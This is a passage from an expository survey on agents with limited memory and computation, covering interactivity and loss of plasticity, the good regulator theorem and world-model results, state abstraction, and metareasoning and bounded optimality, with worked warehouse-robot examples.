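So far, the theorist has chosen a number for the agent's capacity. Lewandowski and colleagues object that such limits can be arbitrary, are hard to measure in practice, and restrict what researchers can gain by building larger agents. They instead derive the limit from the agent's place in the world.

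Their world has to be universal, meaning that it can run any program, and local, meaning that each small part changes by the same rule, based on its immediate surroundings. Conway's Game of Life, which runs on an infinite grid of cells, is an example. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Enthusiasts have built a universal computer out of these cells.

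The agent is an automaton, a simple machine made from a finite set of cells in the grid that forms its world. Some cells receive its input, some hold its internal state, and some carry its output. In each cycle, the input and internal state together determine the output and the next internal state. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the outside world can reach the internal cells only through the input cells, the automaton is equivalent to an agent with a memory acting in a POMDP. This condition is essential because otherwise the world could change the agent's memory other than through an observation. The POMDP has infinitely many states, one for each arrangement of the grid with finitely many live cells.

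The automaton has finite memory, so it can't carry out computations that need unlimited memory, though the world around it can. For example, no finite automaton can check whether the brackets in an arbitrarily long formula balance, because it would have to count without limit. The agent also has a minimum size, so it can't read and write arbitrarily small parts of the grid and perceives the world only coarsely. One of its cycles may take many steps of the world, so it also perceives the world late.

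The further ahead an agent predicts, the more cells it needs to know, because each cell's next state depends on the cells around it. To predict one cell a single step ahead, the agent needs to know a 3-by-3 block, and for two steps a 5-by-5 block. To predict a 100-by-100 square a hundred steps ahead, it needs in general to know a 300-by-300 square, which has nine times as many cells.

### Interactivity

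To show that such an agent should never stop learning, Lewandowski and colleagues have to specify what it is trying to achieve. They propose an objective called interactivity. If $b$ is the agent's behaviour, meaning its series of inputs and outputs, and $K$ is algorithmic complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces something), interactivity is

$$K(b_{\text{future}}) - K(b_{\text{future}} \mid b_{\text{past}})$$

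An agent's interactivity is high when its future behaviour is complex on its own but easy to produce given the past. An agent that always does the same thing scores close to zero because its behaviour is simple, and so does one that tosses coins, because the past doesn't help to predict the tosses. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that interactivity measures a capability for continual adaptation, but they call this a speculative thesis.

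They prove that the highest interactivity an agent can achieve lies between a fraction of its capacity and all of it, give or take a constant. The upper limit seems to need a further assumption, because the proof treats the behaviour as generated by the automaton, but the inputs come from the world. If the world sends a million random bits and then repeats them, the second million are complex yet fully predictable from the first, however small the agent is. The upper limit is better supported when an agent observes only its own actions.

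Algorithmic complexity is uncomputable, so a practical agent needs a substitute. Lewandowski and colleagues give the agent a predictor of its own future behaviour. They compare the errors of a frozen copy of the predictor with those of a copy that keeps learning, and define interactivity as the difference:

$$\sum_{\text{future steps}} \big(\text{error of the frozen copy}^2 - \text{error of the learning copy}^2\big)$$

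The agent therefore seeks behaviour that it can't predict yet but can learn to predict. The main theorem is that an agent with this objective is limited by its capacity and, if it stops learning, does worse than it could.

The argument that the agent must not stop learning has two parts. If the predictor stops learning, the two copies are identical and the score is zero by definition. If the policy stops changing instead, the behaviour follows a fixed pattern that the predictor can eventually master, and the score falls.

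The theorem applies to interactivity and doesn't extend to every goal. Interactivity rewards an agent for having something left to learn, so we would expect an agent that has finished learning to score badly. A robot that earns points for deliveries and has only one gate to learn about can stop learning without losing points. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent able to sustain a given level of interactivity could also learn any behaviour of equal or lower interactivity, including the behaviour that earns the most reward. If that were true, interactivity would be a useful test of agents with other goals, but they don't prove it.

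The original definition also assigns high interactivity to some agents that few people would describe as learning. One example is an automaton that repeatedly plays one long, complicated tune, because the tune is complex but can be predicted from past performances. The automaton has to keep updating its internal state only to keep its place in the tune.

The experiment has no outside world. The agent's only observation is its previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers. A linear predictor learns to forecast the actions, while a deep network, the policy, chooses them. At each step the policy simulates its next ten actions, measures the gap between the frozen predictor and the one that keeps learning, and adjusts itself to widen that gap.

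Lewandowski and colleagues tried two kinds of policy. Networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, can represent complicated curved functions. Deep linear networks leave out that step, so the whole network computes only a linear function. The ReLU networks collapsed and produced actions with no predictable structure. The linear networks sustained their interactivity by producing a slowly changing wave, which a linear predictor could follow from moment to moment but never learn permanently. Adding layers raised the linear networks' score a lot, and widening the layers raised it slightly.

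The more expressive networks did worse, so a lack of capacity can't explain their failure. Unstable training is a likelier cause. The networks had at most four layers, but the calculation ran through them ten times in a row, which made training them as unstable as training a forty-layer network. Lewandowski and colleagues say this instability could partly explain the difference between the two kinds of network.

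### Networks that lose the ability to learn

In other experiments, deep networks have become worse at learning as training continued, a problem known as loss of plasticity. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained networks to distinguish two kinds of object in photographs, with a new pair for each task. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network. The group published a fuller study in *Nature* in 2024. In 2023, Zaheer Abbas and colleagues reported a similar decline in reinforcement learning agents that cycled through a series of Atari games.

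The same problem arose in the Rule 110 experiment, where some of the networks that Kumar and colleagues trained stopped learning. For longer forecasts, the networks needed a correction that kept pulling their weights back towards their starting values. Dohare's group instead resets a few little-used units at a time.

Kumar and colleagues say that their implasticity term directly reflects this loss of plasticity, but the two can have different causes. In the theory, implasticity can result from using a full memory sensibly. The network that scored 77% on its 2,000th task was the same size as when it scored 89% on tasks of the same kind, so it had room for the solution, but its training no longer found it. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* explicitly leaves such training problems out of its theory. Loss of plasticity is therefore good evidence that standard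 training methods suit continual learning badly, but not that the world is too big for the network.

Companies often avoid the problem by replacing the model. In the electricity example, engineers could train a new network from scratch every month on the last twelve months of data. This restores plasticity but discards all the computation that went into the old network, and the new network can't learn patterns that take more than a year of data to detect.

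### The case for simple solutions

Opponents of the big world hypothesis hold that many real problems have fairly simple solutions, which a large network has more than enough capacity to represent. Such a network can learn the solution once and keep it, without continual tracking.

Part of their evidence comes from overparameterised networks, which have more adjustable numbers than they need to fit their training data. Error on new cases often rises as a network approaches the size at which it can just fit its data, then falls as it grows further, a pattern called double descent. Classical statistics suggests that the larger networks should memorise their data and fail on new cases. Chicago Booth describes an explanation by the statisticians Polson and Sokolov, in which a large model works well if its starting assumptions restrict complicated features more tightly than basic ones. For example,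 the numbers −1, 3, 7, 11 fit the rule "add four each time", but they also fit infinitely many more complicated formulas. A model that could represent all of these would still do well if its starting assumptions strongly favoured the simple rule.

Distillation supports the same view. A small network trained to imitate the outputs of a large one typically performs much better than an identical small network trained on the original data. A network of that size can evidently hold a better solution than training on the original data produces. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* concludes that large networks typically use only a fraction of their physical capacity to store information from data, and that much of the rest makes training easier. It also cites findings that larger networks forget less and stay more plastic, so size helps even with the problems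 that continual learning researchers emphasise.

Existing tests of continual learning also tend to favour large agents. Many take a standard collection of images and change the task abruptly, for instance by shuffling the pixels. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that brute-force methods have overcome forgetting on such tests, although they think these methods need too many resources for most real uses. They also point out that once an agent is large enough, extra capacity soon stops improving its results on these tests. They consider this a fault in the tests, but an opponent could argue that the problems were never very big.

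Supporters of the hypothesis cite the steady gains from making language models larger, the success of tracking in Go, and the argument that the world grows along with the computers in it. According to Amii, Javed also showed that algorithms that work well in overparameterised networks can fail when the world is much bigger than the agent, and he recommended algorithms that learn continually and use little computation.

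Much of this evidence doesn't bear on the disagreement. An "overparameterised" network is large relative to its training data, not the world, so it can easily fit a million photographs and still be tiny next to everything a camera might see. Steady gains from size show that a network hasn't yet reached the best solution, but they don't show that it should keep adapting, since a larger network that learns once and stops might gain just as much. A more direct test would give two agents the same memory and computation, let one keep adapting while the other settles on the best fixed solution it can find, and repeat the comparison with larger agents. If the hypothesis holds for a problem, the adapting agent should keep its lead at every size engineers can build. In the warehouse with two busy aisles, the lead disappears at six bits.

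## How much of the world must a competent agent model?

The robot in the warehouse with two busy aisles did its job perfectly with six bits of memory, which held no information about the shelves, the boxes or the customers. Many agents seem to manage with very little information about their surroundings, but a well-known theorem appears to rule this out. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it.

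### What the theorem proves

In Conant and Ashby's setting, the system produces an event $s$, the regulator responds with $r$, and together these determine an outcome $z$. They call a regulator optimal if the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, which means they are as predictable as possible. The proof has four steps.

1. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes answers the same event with two responses that lead to different outcomes.
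2. Shifting some probability towards the response with the commoner outcome would make the outcomes more predictable, so the regulator wasn't optimal after all.
3. All its responses to a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without loss.
4. What remains is a fixed rule, $r = h(s)$, that gives one response to each event.

The word "model" in the title refers to this rule. The rule doesn't have to predict anything, and $h$ can give the same response to every event. A warehouse lift that always pushes at full force against a steel stop raises every load to the same height, so under this definition it counts as a model of its loads. The theorem also covers only the simplest optimal regulators. If two buttons do the same thing, a regulator that tosses a coin to choose between them is optimal without following a fixed rule. Conant and Ashby acknowledge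 such regulators and call them "unnecessarily complex".

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth says the original Good Regulator paper may have the most misleading title and summary he has seen in mathematics. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the proof to partly random outcomes, but a fixed rule for responding to events is still very different from what most people mean by a model.

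A thermostat turns the heater on below 19 degrees and off above 21, with no information about the walls, the weather or the people in the room. If a model must predict what happens next, the thermostat is a counterexample to the slogan that every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. But it does fit Conant and Ashby's sense of "model", because its response is a fixed function of the temperature and whether the heater is already on.

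### Brooks's robots

The roboticist Rodney Brooks built a research programme on machines of this kind. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he argued that a robot should use the world as its own best model. Robots at the time typically built an internal map and planned on it before moving, so the map could be out of date by the time they moved. Brooks instead built his robots from layers of simple behaviours, each connecting sensors fairly directly to motors. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, and a higher one made it wander.

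One of these robots, Herbert, roamed the offices at MIT and collected empty drink cans. Its hand closed whenever something broke a beam between its fingers, so the hand needed no signal from the rest of the robot that a can was there. Brooks also appealed to evolution, which took far longer to produce animals that move and perceive well than to get from those animals to human reasoning.

This approach works when the robot can sense what it needs at the moment it needs it. The robot that shuttles between two identical docks can't, so it does badly without memory. Herbert also had only one job. Brooks showed that some competent behaviour needs no map, but not how far an agent can go without one.

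### Beliefs that an observer supplies

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, defend the slogan by redefining what it means to have a model. Their agent has an internal state $x$, which determines its action and changes with each sensor reading. The environment has a state $y$. An observer picks a "good set" of pairs $(x, y)$, the situations in which the agent is doing its job. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set $R$ of good pairs that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

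The observer can then read beliefs off $R$. When the agent is in state $x$, its "belief" is the set of environment states that $R$ allows alongside $x$:

$$\psi(x) = \{\, y : (x, y) \in R \,\}$$

The robot with the two docks remembers only which way to drive next. Its good pairs are "drive east" at the west dock and "drive west" at the east dock. After each trip the robot is at the other dock and its memory has flipped, so it never leaves this set. An observer can therefore say that a robot whose memory reads "drive east" believes it is at the west dock. This belief is correct, and it changes correctly when the robot moves.

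Virgo and colleagues prove that any good regulator can be interpreted as having beliefs about its environment. These beliefs update consistently with the environment's dynamics and with each sensor reading, though the agent may forget details, and they always imply that the regulator is succeeding at its task. The proof covers agents that see only part of their environment, but it applies only to deterministic systems.

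The theorem also covers a doorstop, which has one internal state and so always "believes" that the world is somewhere in $R$. Virgo and colleagues accept that this model is trivial and contrast it with that of a detective, whose beliefs would change with every clue. They also stress that the beliefs depend partly on the observer, who chose the good set and $R$. Because some jobs require no built-in knowledge, the theorem doesn't set a minimum amount that a designer must include.

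### Shared information

In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, Ruffini (2025) tries to quantify how much a regulator must know. The world and the regulator are both programs, $W$ and $R$. The regulator is good if switching it on lowers the algorithmic complexity of the world's output, and $\Delta$ is the size of that drop in bits. Let $M$ be the number of bits that knowing one program saves in describing the other. In this theory, the regulator contains a model of the world if $M$ is greater than zero.

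Ruffini gives shorter programs a higher prior probability, as AIXI does, and asks which pairs of programs could explain the simple output. The theorem says that each pair has a probability of at most

$$C \cdot 2^{M - \Delta}$$

where $C$ is a constant. If the regulator simplifies the output by 100 bits and shares only 80 bits with the world, that explanation is penalised by a factor of about a million.

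Ruffini concludes that a successful regulator with little shared information is exponentially unlikely. This doesn't seem to follow, because the theorem limits the probability of each explanation separately, and there may be very many explanations. Suppose a machine broadcasts one of $2^{100}$ random-looking messages unless someone holds down its mute button. A regulator that always holds the button makes the output about 100 bits simpler and shares almost no information with the message. Each such machine is very improbable, but there are $2^{100}$ of them, and their combined probability need not be small.

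Control engineers have a stricter result, the internal model principle. In a linear system, a controller can cancel a class of disturbances perfectly, even when the system's parameters are slightly off, only if it contains a copy of whatever generates those disturbances. To cancel a steady hum, for example, it needs an oscillator of the same frequency. Ruffini notes that no equally general result is available for nonlinear systems.

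### Reading a model out of behaviour

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that can pursue many goals, unlike the mute button and the doorstop, which each have a single job. The paper proves that such an agent's behaviour reveals how its environment works.

They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that its rules never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state at every step and doesn't randomise. Its goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or choices between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth at most $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance.

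To extract the model, an experimenter offers the agent a series of either-or goals. For example, to find out how often the warehouse gate opens, the experimenter has the robot try it ten times. The robot's first move commits it to either "at most $r$ openings" or "more than $r$ openings", and it succeeds if the outcome it chose occurs. If each try has a 90% chance of opening the gate, the chance of at most eight openings is 26% and the chance of at most nine is 65%. A perfect robot therefore chooses "more than $r$" for every $r$ up to eight, and switches to "at most $r$" at nine. From that switch alone, the experimenter can work out that the gate opens between about 84% and 93% of the time.

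Repeating this for every state, action and possible next state produces a complete table of transition probabilities. If $p$ is a true probability, the error in its estimate is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The error for the gate is at most 4.5 percentage points when goals have depth 101 and the robot achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate. If the robot achieves only 10% of that rate, the error could be as large as 13 points, but at depth 1,001 it is at most about 4. Even an agent that usually fails at long goals must therefore have an accurate model.

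Rare events are an exception. If an event happens once in a thousand tries, the same bound for the better robot at depth 101 allows an error of nearly five times the true probability, so the robot can be competent without having learned how often the event occurs.

Agents that care only about the next step are another exception. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for immediate goals, its policy contains no information about the probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

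They tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from records of random behaviour, and longer records let them handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's competence assumption. But the average error of the extracted model still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ was the greatest depth at which the agent's average shortfall stayed within 4%.

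Richens and colleagues conclude, in answer to Brooks, that there is no "model-free" route to general agents. This is a good answer to anyone who hopes to build a highly general agent without learning how the world works. But the theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains this information, not how the agent works inside. An enormous table of goals and responses would meet the theorem's conditions without doing any planning. Herbert isn't a counterexample, because its task didn't require it to predict how often gates open.

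### How much one goal requires

The either-or goals are open to the objection that they practically ask the agent for the probabilities. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, call this class of goals unnatural and study an agent that maximises a single reward instead. They start from complete ignorance, in which all transition tables are equally likely. Learning the optimal policy for any reward that isn't the same in every state then provides exactly

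$$N \log_2 m \text{ bits}$$

of information about an environment with $N$ states and $m$ actions. This is the number of bits needed to name one of the $m^N$ possible policies, and each of them turns out to be optimal in an equal share of environments.

With the experiment's 20 states and 5 actions, a policy that picks one action in each state takes about 46 bits to specify. The full transition table has 1,900 independent numbers, so even one bit for each would take 1,900 bits. An agent with one goal can therefore act perfectly while its behaviour carries only a small fraction of the information in the table.

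*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) similarly concludes that when an agent performs well on a limited set of tasks, its policy encodes a model of only the part of the world that those tasks involve. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that real agents always perform well on only a limited set of tasks. They prove that if an agent's fixed response to each state falls short of optimal, then whatever the standard of competence, the agent will fail to meet it on some sufficiently deep goal. Because small shortfalls compound, an agent that is 99% as good as possible at one step is only 37% as good as possible at a goal that repeats the step a hundred times.

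Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time. A web agent may need an accurate model of what happens when it logs in, but not of most other pages. When the agent rarely fails, their error bound shrinks as $1/n$, which is faster than in the original theorem. But their procedure takes the true probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices agree with it, so it is better suited to auditing an agent in a known environment than to learning about an unknown one.

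### When the agent can't see the state

Richens and colleagues left the case of partial observability open. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends their theorem to this case. It also covers agents that randomise, provided that they achieve more than half the best possible success rate. On an either-or goal, an agent can always get half by tossing a coin. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent.

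This is less surprising than it sounds, because the goals still refer to true states. Only the agent's first move takes skill, and to choose it well the agent must somehow already know the probabilities. After that, it can wander at random until it has tried the gate often enough, and it may succeed without ever finding out. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent that always saw the same thing could be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying world.

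Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, uses goals that refer only to observations. At some point in its history, the agent must bet on whether certain actions will be followed by a particular observation. Suppose the probability of that observation is 80% after one history and 20% after another. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the two wins half the time on average, when it could have won 80% of the time. An agent with a low average loss must therefore distinguish such histories in its memory.

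An agent can always bet correctly without knowing the exact probabilities. Its bets reveal only whether each event is more or less likely than not. To find the probability, the experimenter must offer the same bet against lotteries with different odds and see at what odds the agent switches to the lottery. Nayebi notes that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

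### Merging states

If an agent needs only the distinctions that matter for its goals, a small agent can ignore the rest. The simplest way is state abstraction, in which the agent treats several states as one. In a fully observable environment, merging states loses nothing if, for every pair of merged states, each action has the same expected reward in both and the same probability of leading to each group of merged states.

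Suppose a robot fetches boxes one at a time. Each box is in aisle 1 or aisle 2 and is either fragile or sturdy. The robot chooses an aisle and a firm or gentle grip. A firm grip crushes fragile boxes, and a gentle grip lets sturdy boxes slip and get scratched, but either grip gets the box to the packing bench. The next box is in the same aisle as the last one four times in five, and it is equally likely to be fragile or sturdy.

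| True state | Merged state | Best action if damage doesn't matter | Best action if damage matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle 1, fragile | Aisle 1 | Aisle 1, either grip | Aisle 1, gentle grip |
| Aisle 1, sturdy | Aisle 1 | Aisle 1, either grip | Aisle 1, firm grip |
| Aisle 2, fragile | Aisle 2 | Aisle 2, either grip | Aisle 2, gentle grip |
| Aisle 2, sturdy | Aisle 2 | Aisle 2, either grip | Aisle 2, firm grip |

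If the robot earns 10 points for any box it brings, it can merge the four states into two and still earn 10 points every time. If it earns 10 points only for undamaged boxes, it can't use the merged model to choose a grip, so it damages half the boxes and averages 5 points.

An agent may need to distinguish far fewer states than its world has. The warehouse with a thousand shelf places has about $10^{301}$ arrangements of stock, but a robot that has to fetch one particular box may need to know only which of the thousand places holds it, if the other boxes don't block the robot's way.

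An agent can sometimes merge more states. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) compares several rules for merging them. An agent that plans with merged states still acts optimally if each action has the same long-run value in all the states merged together, even if it leads to different places. If those states share only the same best action, planning with them can produce a suboptimal policy.

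### Models that are wrong where it doesn't matter

A model can also keep all the states and be wrong about what happens in them. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 0 points or a state worth 10, with equal probability. A model that predicts a certain arrival in some third state, worth 5, is false, but it gives the action the right value. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) call such a model value-equivalent to the environment. For every policy $\pi$ and every value function $v$ in some chosen set, the model must give the same result as the environment for

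$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,\text{reward} + \gamma\, v(\text{next state})\,\big]$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The false model above fails as soon as the set includes a goal for which the third state is worth less than the average of the other two. Each policy or value function added to the set rules out more models, until only the true one is left. This fits with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, in which a wide range of goals leaves the agent no room for error.

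DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero uses a model of this kind. The model learns to predict rewards, values and good moves, but it isn't trained to predict what the board or screen will look like.

An agent that can't see the state, and can't store a full belief state, needs a cheaper summary of its history. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022) define an "approximate information state" as a summary that does two things reasonably well. It predicts the next reward to within some error $\varepsilon$, and it predicts the next summary. If the error in predicting the next summary changes its expected value by at most $\eta$, an agent that plans with these summaries loses at most

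$$\frac{2(\varepsilon + \gamma\eta)}{1 - \gamma}$$

compared with the best policy that uses the whole history. Each step adds an error of at most $\varepsilon + \gamma\eta$, and dividing by $1 - \gamma$ adds up the discounted errors over all future steps. The 2 is there because the agent may overrate its own plan and underrate a better one.

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.2$ and a discount factor of 0.9, the loss is at most 5.6 points. With a discount factor of 0.99, the loss could be almost 60 points, so an agent that plans far ahead needs a more accurate summary. The summary doesn't have to reconstruct the hidden state for the bound to hold, and an agent can learn a summary from experience by training it to make these two predictions. The bound applies to a particular reward, so a new reward may need a different summary.

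### Several levels of detail

An agent with many goals could keep several models at different levels of detail. A warehouse robot might plan its day in terms of orders and aisles, and switch to weights and friction only when it has to lift something. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* points out that standard probability theory doesn't explain well how to do this. The agent has to decide when the coarse model is no longer good enough, and it has to keep the models consistent. If the robot finds a box too heavy to lift, for example, it should also change its plan for the day.

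Replacing a model raises a further problem, because the agent's goals may be defined in terms of the old one. Peter de Blanc described this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An ontology here is the set of states or things that a model contains. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for each order delivered, and in its model an order is either delivered or not. It then adopts a better model, in which orders consist of parcels that travel separately. The old goal does not define a score for an order with only one of its two parcels delivered.

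De Blanc proposes looking for a translation between the two models that preserves how they behave. As far as possible, translating a state and then acting should give the same result as acting and then translating. The agent can then value each new state by the old states it corresponds to. If the half-delivered order translates as "delivered" with probability one half, it is worth 5 points.

The translation relies on how states lead to one another, which may not capture why anyone wanted the goal. A customer who ordered two books may be glad to receive one, but a customer who ordered a left shoe and a right shoe can't use one without the other. The two orders can have exactly the same dynamics in the new model, in which case the translation would give each half-delivery 5 points.

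## What is the best an agent can do with limited computation?

A model that leaves out most of the world still takes time to use. The controller directing fifty warehouse robots has roughly $10^{35}$ joint moves to choose from at each step, so it couldn't compare them all even with a perfect model. Expected utility defines the best move, but it doesn't specify which calculations the controller should do before the robots need their instructions.

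Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), use chess to show why a good decision also has to be timely. A program that searches every line of play to the end will find the right move, but it may take $10^{50}$ times too long, so in a tournament it would lose on time. An agent that has to act before it has finished thinking needs a different standard. Under the oldest proposal, Herbert Simon's satisficing, the agent only has to find an option that is good enough, rather than optimise.

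### Good enough

A satisficer examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches its aspiration level, the value it counts as good enough. The level rises if good options turn up easily and falls if they are hard to find. Simon's 1955 paper gives the example of someone selling a house, who starts by holding out for a high price and then, without calculating any probabilities, adjusts it in response to the offers that come in until a buyer meets it.

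This resembles optimising when searching uses up some of the reward. Suppose each offer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 points, and waiting for each one uses up 2 points. If an optimiser has an offer of $r$, the next offer will improve on it by $(100-r)^2/200$ on average. That equals 2 when $r$ is 80, so the optimiser should accept the first offer of 80 or more.

Both sellers accept the first offer above some level, but they set that level differently. The optimiser has to know the spread of offers and the cost of waiting, and calculate the level from them. The satisficer does none of this and may end up with a different level.

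| Acceptance level | Average number of offers | Average offer accepted | Average result after waiting costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.5 | 80 | 75 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| 95 | 20 | 97.5 | 57.5 |

In this example, a satisficer that aims 20 points too low loses only 5 points, while one that aims 15 points too high loses more than 22. A rough level can therefore be nearly as good as the exact one, provided it isn't too high.

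Simon's rule doesn't specify where the aspiration level should start or how fast it should change. Lowering it too readily leads a seller to take a poor offer, but the house may never sell if the level stays fixed. Russell and Subramanian accept that researchers could calculate the best level for certain problems, but they say this work produced no general theory of how to design a limited agent. The work took the agent's basic design for granted and adjusted only the level.

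The house seller's task is also easy in one respect, because the seller can see what an offer is worth. A chess player has to calculate how good a move is, and so has to decide what to calculate.

### When to stop thinking

An agent can treat a calculation like a growl in the tiger game, as information worth having only if it might change the agent's choice. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces this idea to 1968, when Matheson applied information value theory to computation and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed using the same idea to control search in chess programs. Good later defined "type II rationality" as maximising expected utility after allowing for the resources that deliberation uses. Reasoning about which reasoning to do is called metareasoning.

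An agent with limited computation should keep computing as long as some computation has positive value, and then take the action that looks best. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines this value of computation as the expected improvement in the decision from performing the computation and then continuing optimally, minus a penalty for the computations involved.

Suppose the best action an agent has found so far is worth 5 points. Another action is equally likely to be worth 8 or 0, and a calculation would show which. Without the calculation, the agent takes the 5, because the other action averages only 4. If it does the calculation first, it gets 8 half the time and 5 the other half, an average of 6.5. The calculation adds 1.5 points on average, so the agent should do it only if the computation lowers its score by less than that.

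When several calculations are available, choosing among them becomes a planning problem of its own. The states are the agent's beliefs, and the possible moves are the calculations, plus the option to stop. If each calculation costs $c$, the agent tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \mu_i - c\,N\big]$$

where $N$ is the number of calculations it performs and $\mu_i$ is the expected value of action $i$ once it has finished them. Hay and colleagues prove that under the best policy the average number of calculations is at most the value of perfect information divided by $c$. In the example, knowing everything is worth 1.5 points. If an agent could get at the answer only through many small calculations costing 0.1 each, it should do no more than 15 of them on average.

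That limit applies only to the average. Suppose a robot's usual route gets it to the bench on time half the time. A new route does so either one time in three or two times in three, the two rates are equally likely, and the robot can simulate trips along it. As with the growls, only the lead of successes over failures matters. If being on time earns the robot 1 point and each simulation loses it 0.006 points, it should stop once successes or failures are ahead by two. But whenever the two are level, there is a four in nine chance that one of the next two simulations succeeds and the other fails, which leaves them level again. The robot has about a 0.03% chance of still being undecided after twenty simulations, and no number of simulations is certain to be enough.

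Working out the best policy for thinking takes a lot of computation, so programs often look only one step ahead, estimating the value of each calculation as if they had to act right after it. This estimate can be wrong when a single result isn't enough to change the decision. Suppose a robot's usual route is worth 5 points, and a short cut is worth 9 if both of its gates will be free and nothing otherwise. Each gate is free with probability one half, and the robot loses 0.3 points for each gate it checks in the timetable.

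The short cut is initially worth 2.25 points on average. If the first gate turns out to be free, it is worth 4.5, which is still less than the 5 points from the usual route. A robot that looks one step ahead therefore concludes that checking the first gate is pointless, and takes the usual route. But a robot that is willing to check both gates will find them free a quarter of the time and gain 4 points over the usual route, or 1 point on average. It needs to check the second gate only if the first is free, so the checks subtract 0.45 points on average, leaving it 0.55 points ahead.

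Hay and colleagues prove that, when every calculation lowers the agent's utility by the same fixed amount, the one-step rule can stop too early but never too late, because the best policy continues calculating whenever the rule does. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, admit that the one-step assumption is untenable in general. But their Othello program relied on it and soundly beat a standard search program that evaluated positions in the same way, while examining significantly fewer positions.

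The theory also exposes a flaw in many tree-search planners, which choose what to simulate with "bandit" rules. Mathematicians designed these rules for gamblers facing a row of slot machines. A gambler should soon avoid a bad machine because playing it loses money. Simulating a bad action does no extra harm, but a bandit rule still steers the planner away from actions that look poor so far, even when simulating one of them further might change the decision. Bandit rules also don't determine when to stop simulating. Hay and colleagues designed rules based on the value of computation, and these did better than bandit rules both on single decisions and in Go.

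### Deciding how long to decide

Estimating the value of a calculation is itself a calculation. Suppose an agent can take 5 points without thinking, or first do a calculation that adds 1.5 points but uses up 1, for a net gain of 0.5. If working this out uses up another 0.6 points, the agent ends with 4.9, less than the 5.5 it would have had by calculating at once or the 5 it could have taken without thinking. To know whether the estimate was worth making, it would have needed another estimate, and so on without end.

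Russell and Subramanian's main objection to type II rationality is that it leaves out the computation needed to choose what to compute. They read it as requiring the agent to perform, for each decision, whichever series of calculations leads to the best result. Finding that series is often harder than making the original decision.

In practice the regress ends when the agent follows a rule that takes little computation and that it doesn't question, such as the Othello program's one-step rule. Russell and Wefald also prepared parts of the estimates in advance, so that the program could judge each calculation quickly during play.

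Limited computation has become a practical problem for AI agents that run for long periods. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, contrasts these agents with the "process", the unit of work in an operating system. A process gets its resource limits from outside, and its termination is "simply an event, never a decision to be weighed". Foster attributes the runaway resource use of some deployed agents to building them on the process model, and argues for budgets tied to the agent's goal. In metareasoning terms, these agents lack an estimate of the value of further computation.

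Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, proposes a test that rewards an agent for learning to predict its observations better and penalizes it for observing, acting, computing and storing memories. Csaky predicts that an agent that shifts its effort between looking, acting and thinking as circumstances change will beat one with a fixed schedule and the same total budget. If a well-tuned fixed schedule does equally well, the effort spent deciding how to divide the budget probably cancelled out the benefit of adapting. This is still a hypothesis, but the test would make the regress measurable.

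### The best program for the machine

Any cheap rule stops the regress, which leaves the problem of finding the best one. Russell and Subramanian's answer, bounded optimality, is to optimise the agent's whole program instead of its separate actions or thoughts. Let $M$ be a machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ the set of programs it can run, and $\mathbf{E}$ a set of environments with a probability for each. The value $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ is the average result of running program $l$ on that machine in those environments. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

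$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

The definition includes no separate penalty for thinking time, because the environment keeps changing while the program runs. A program that thinks too long, or spends too long deciding how long to think, already gets a worse result. And because the choice is limited to programs the machine can run, some program always meets the standard. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs. At least one of them has the best expected score against chess grandmasters under tournament rules, though nobody knows which.

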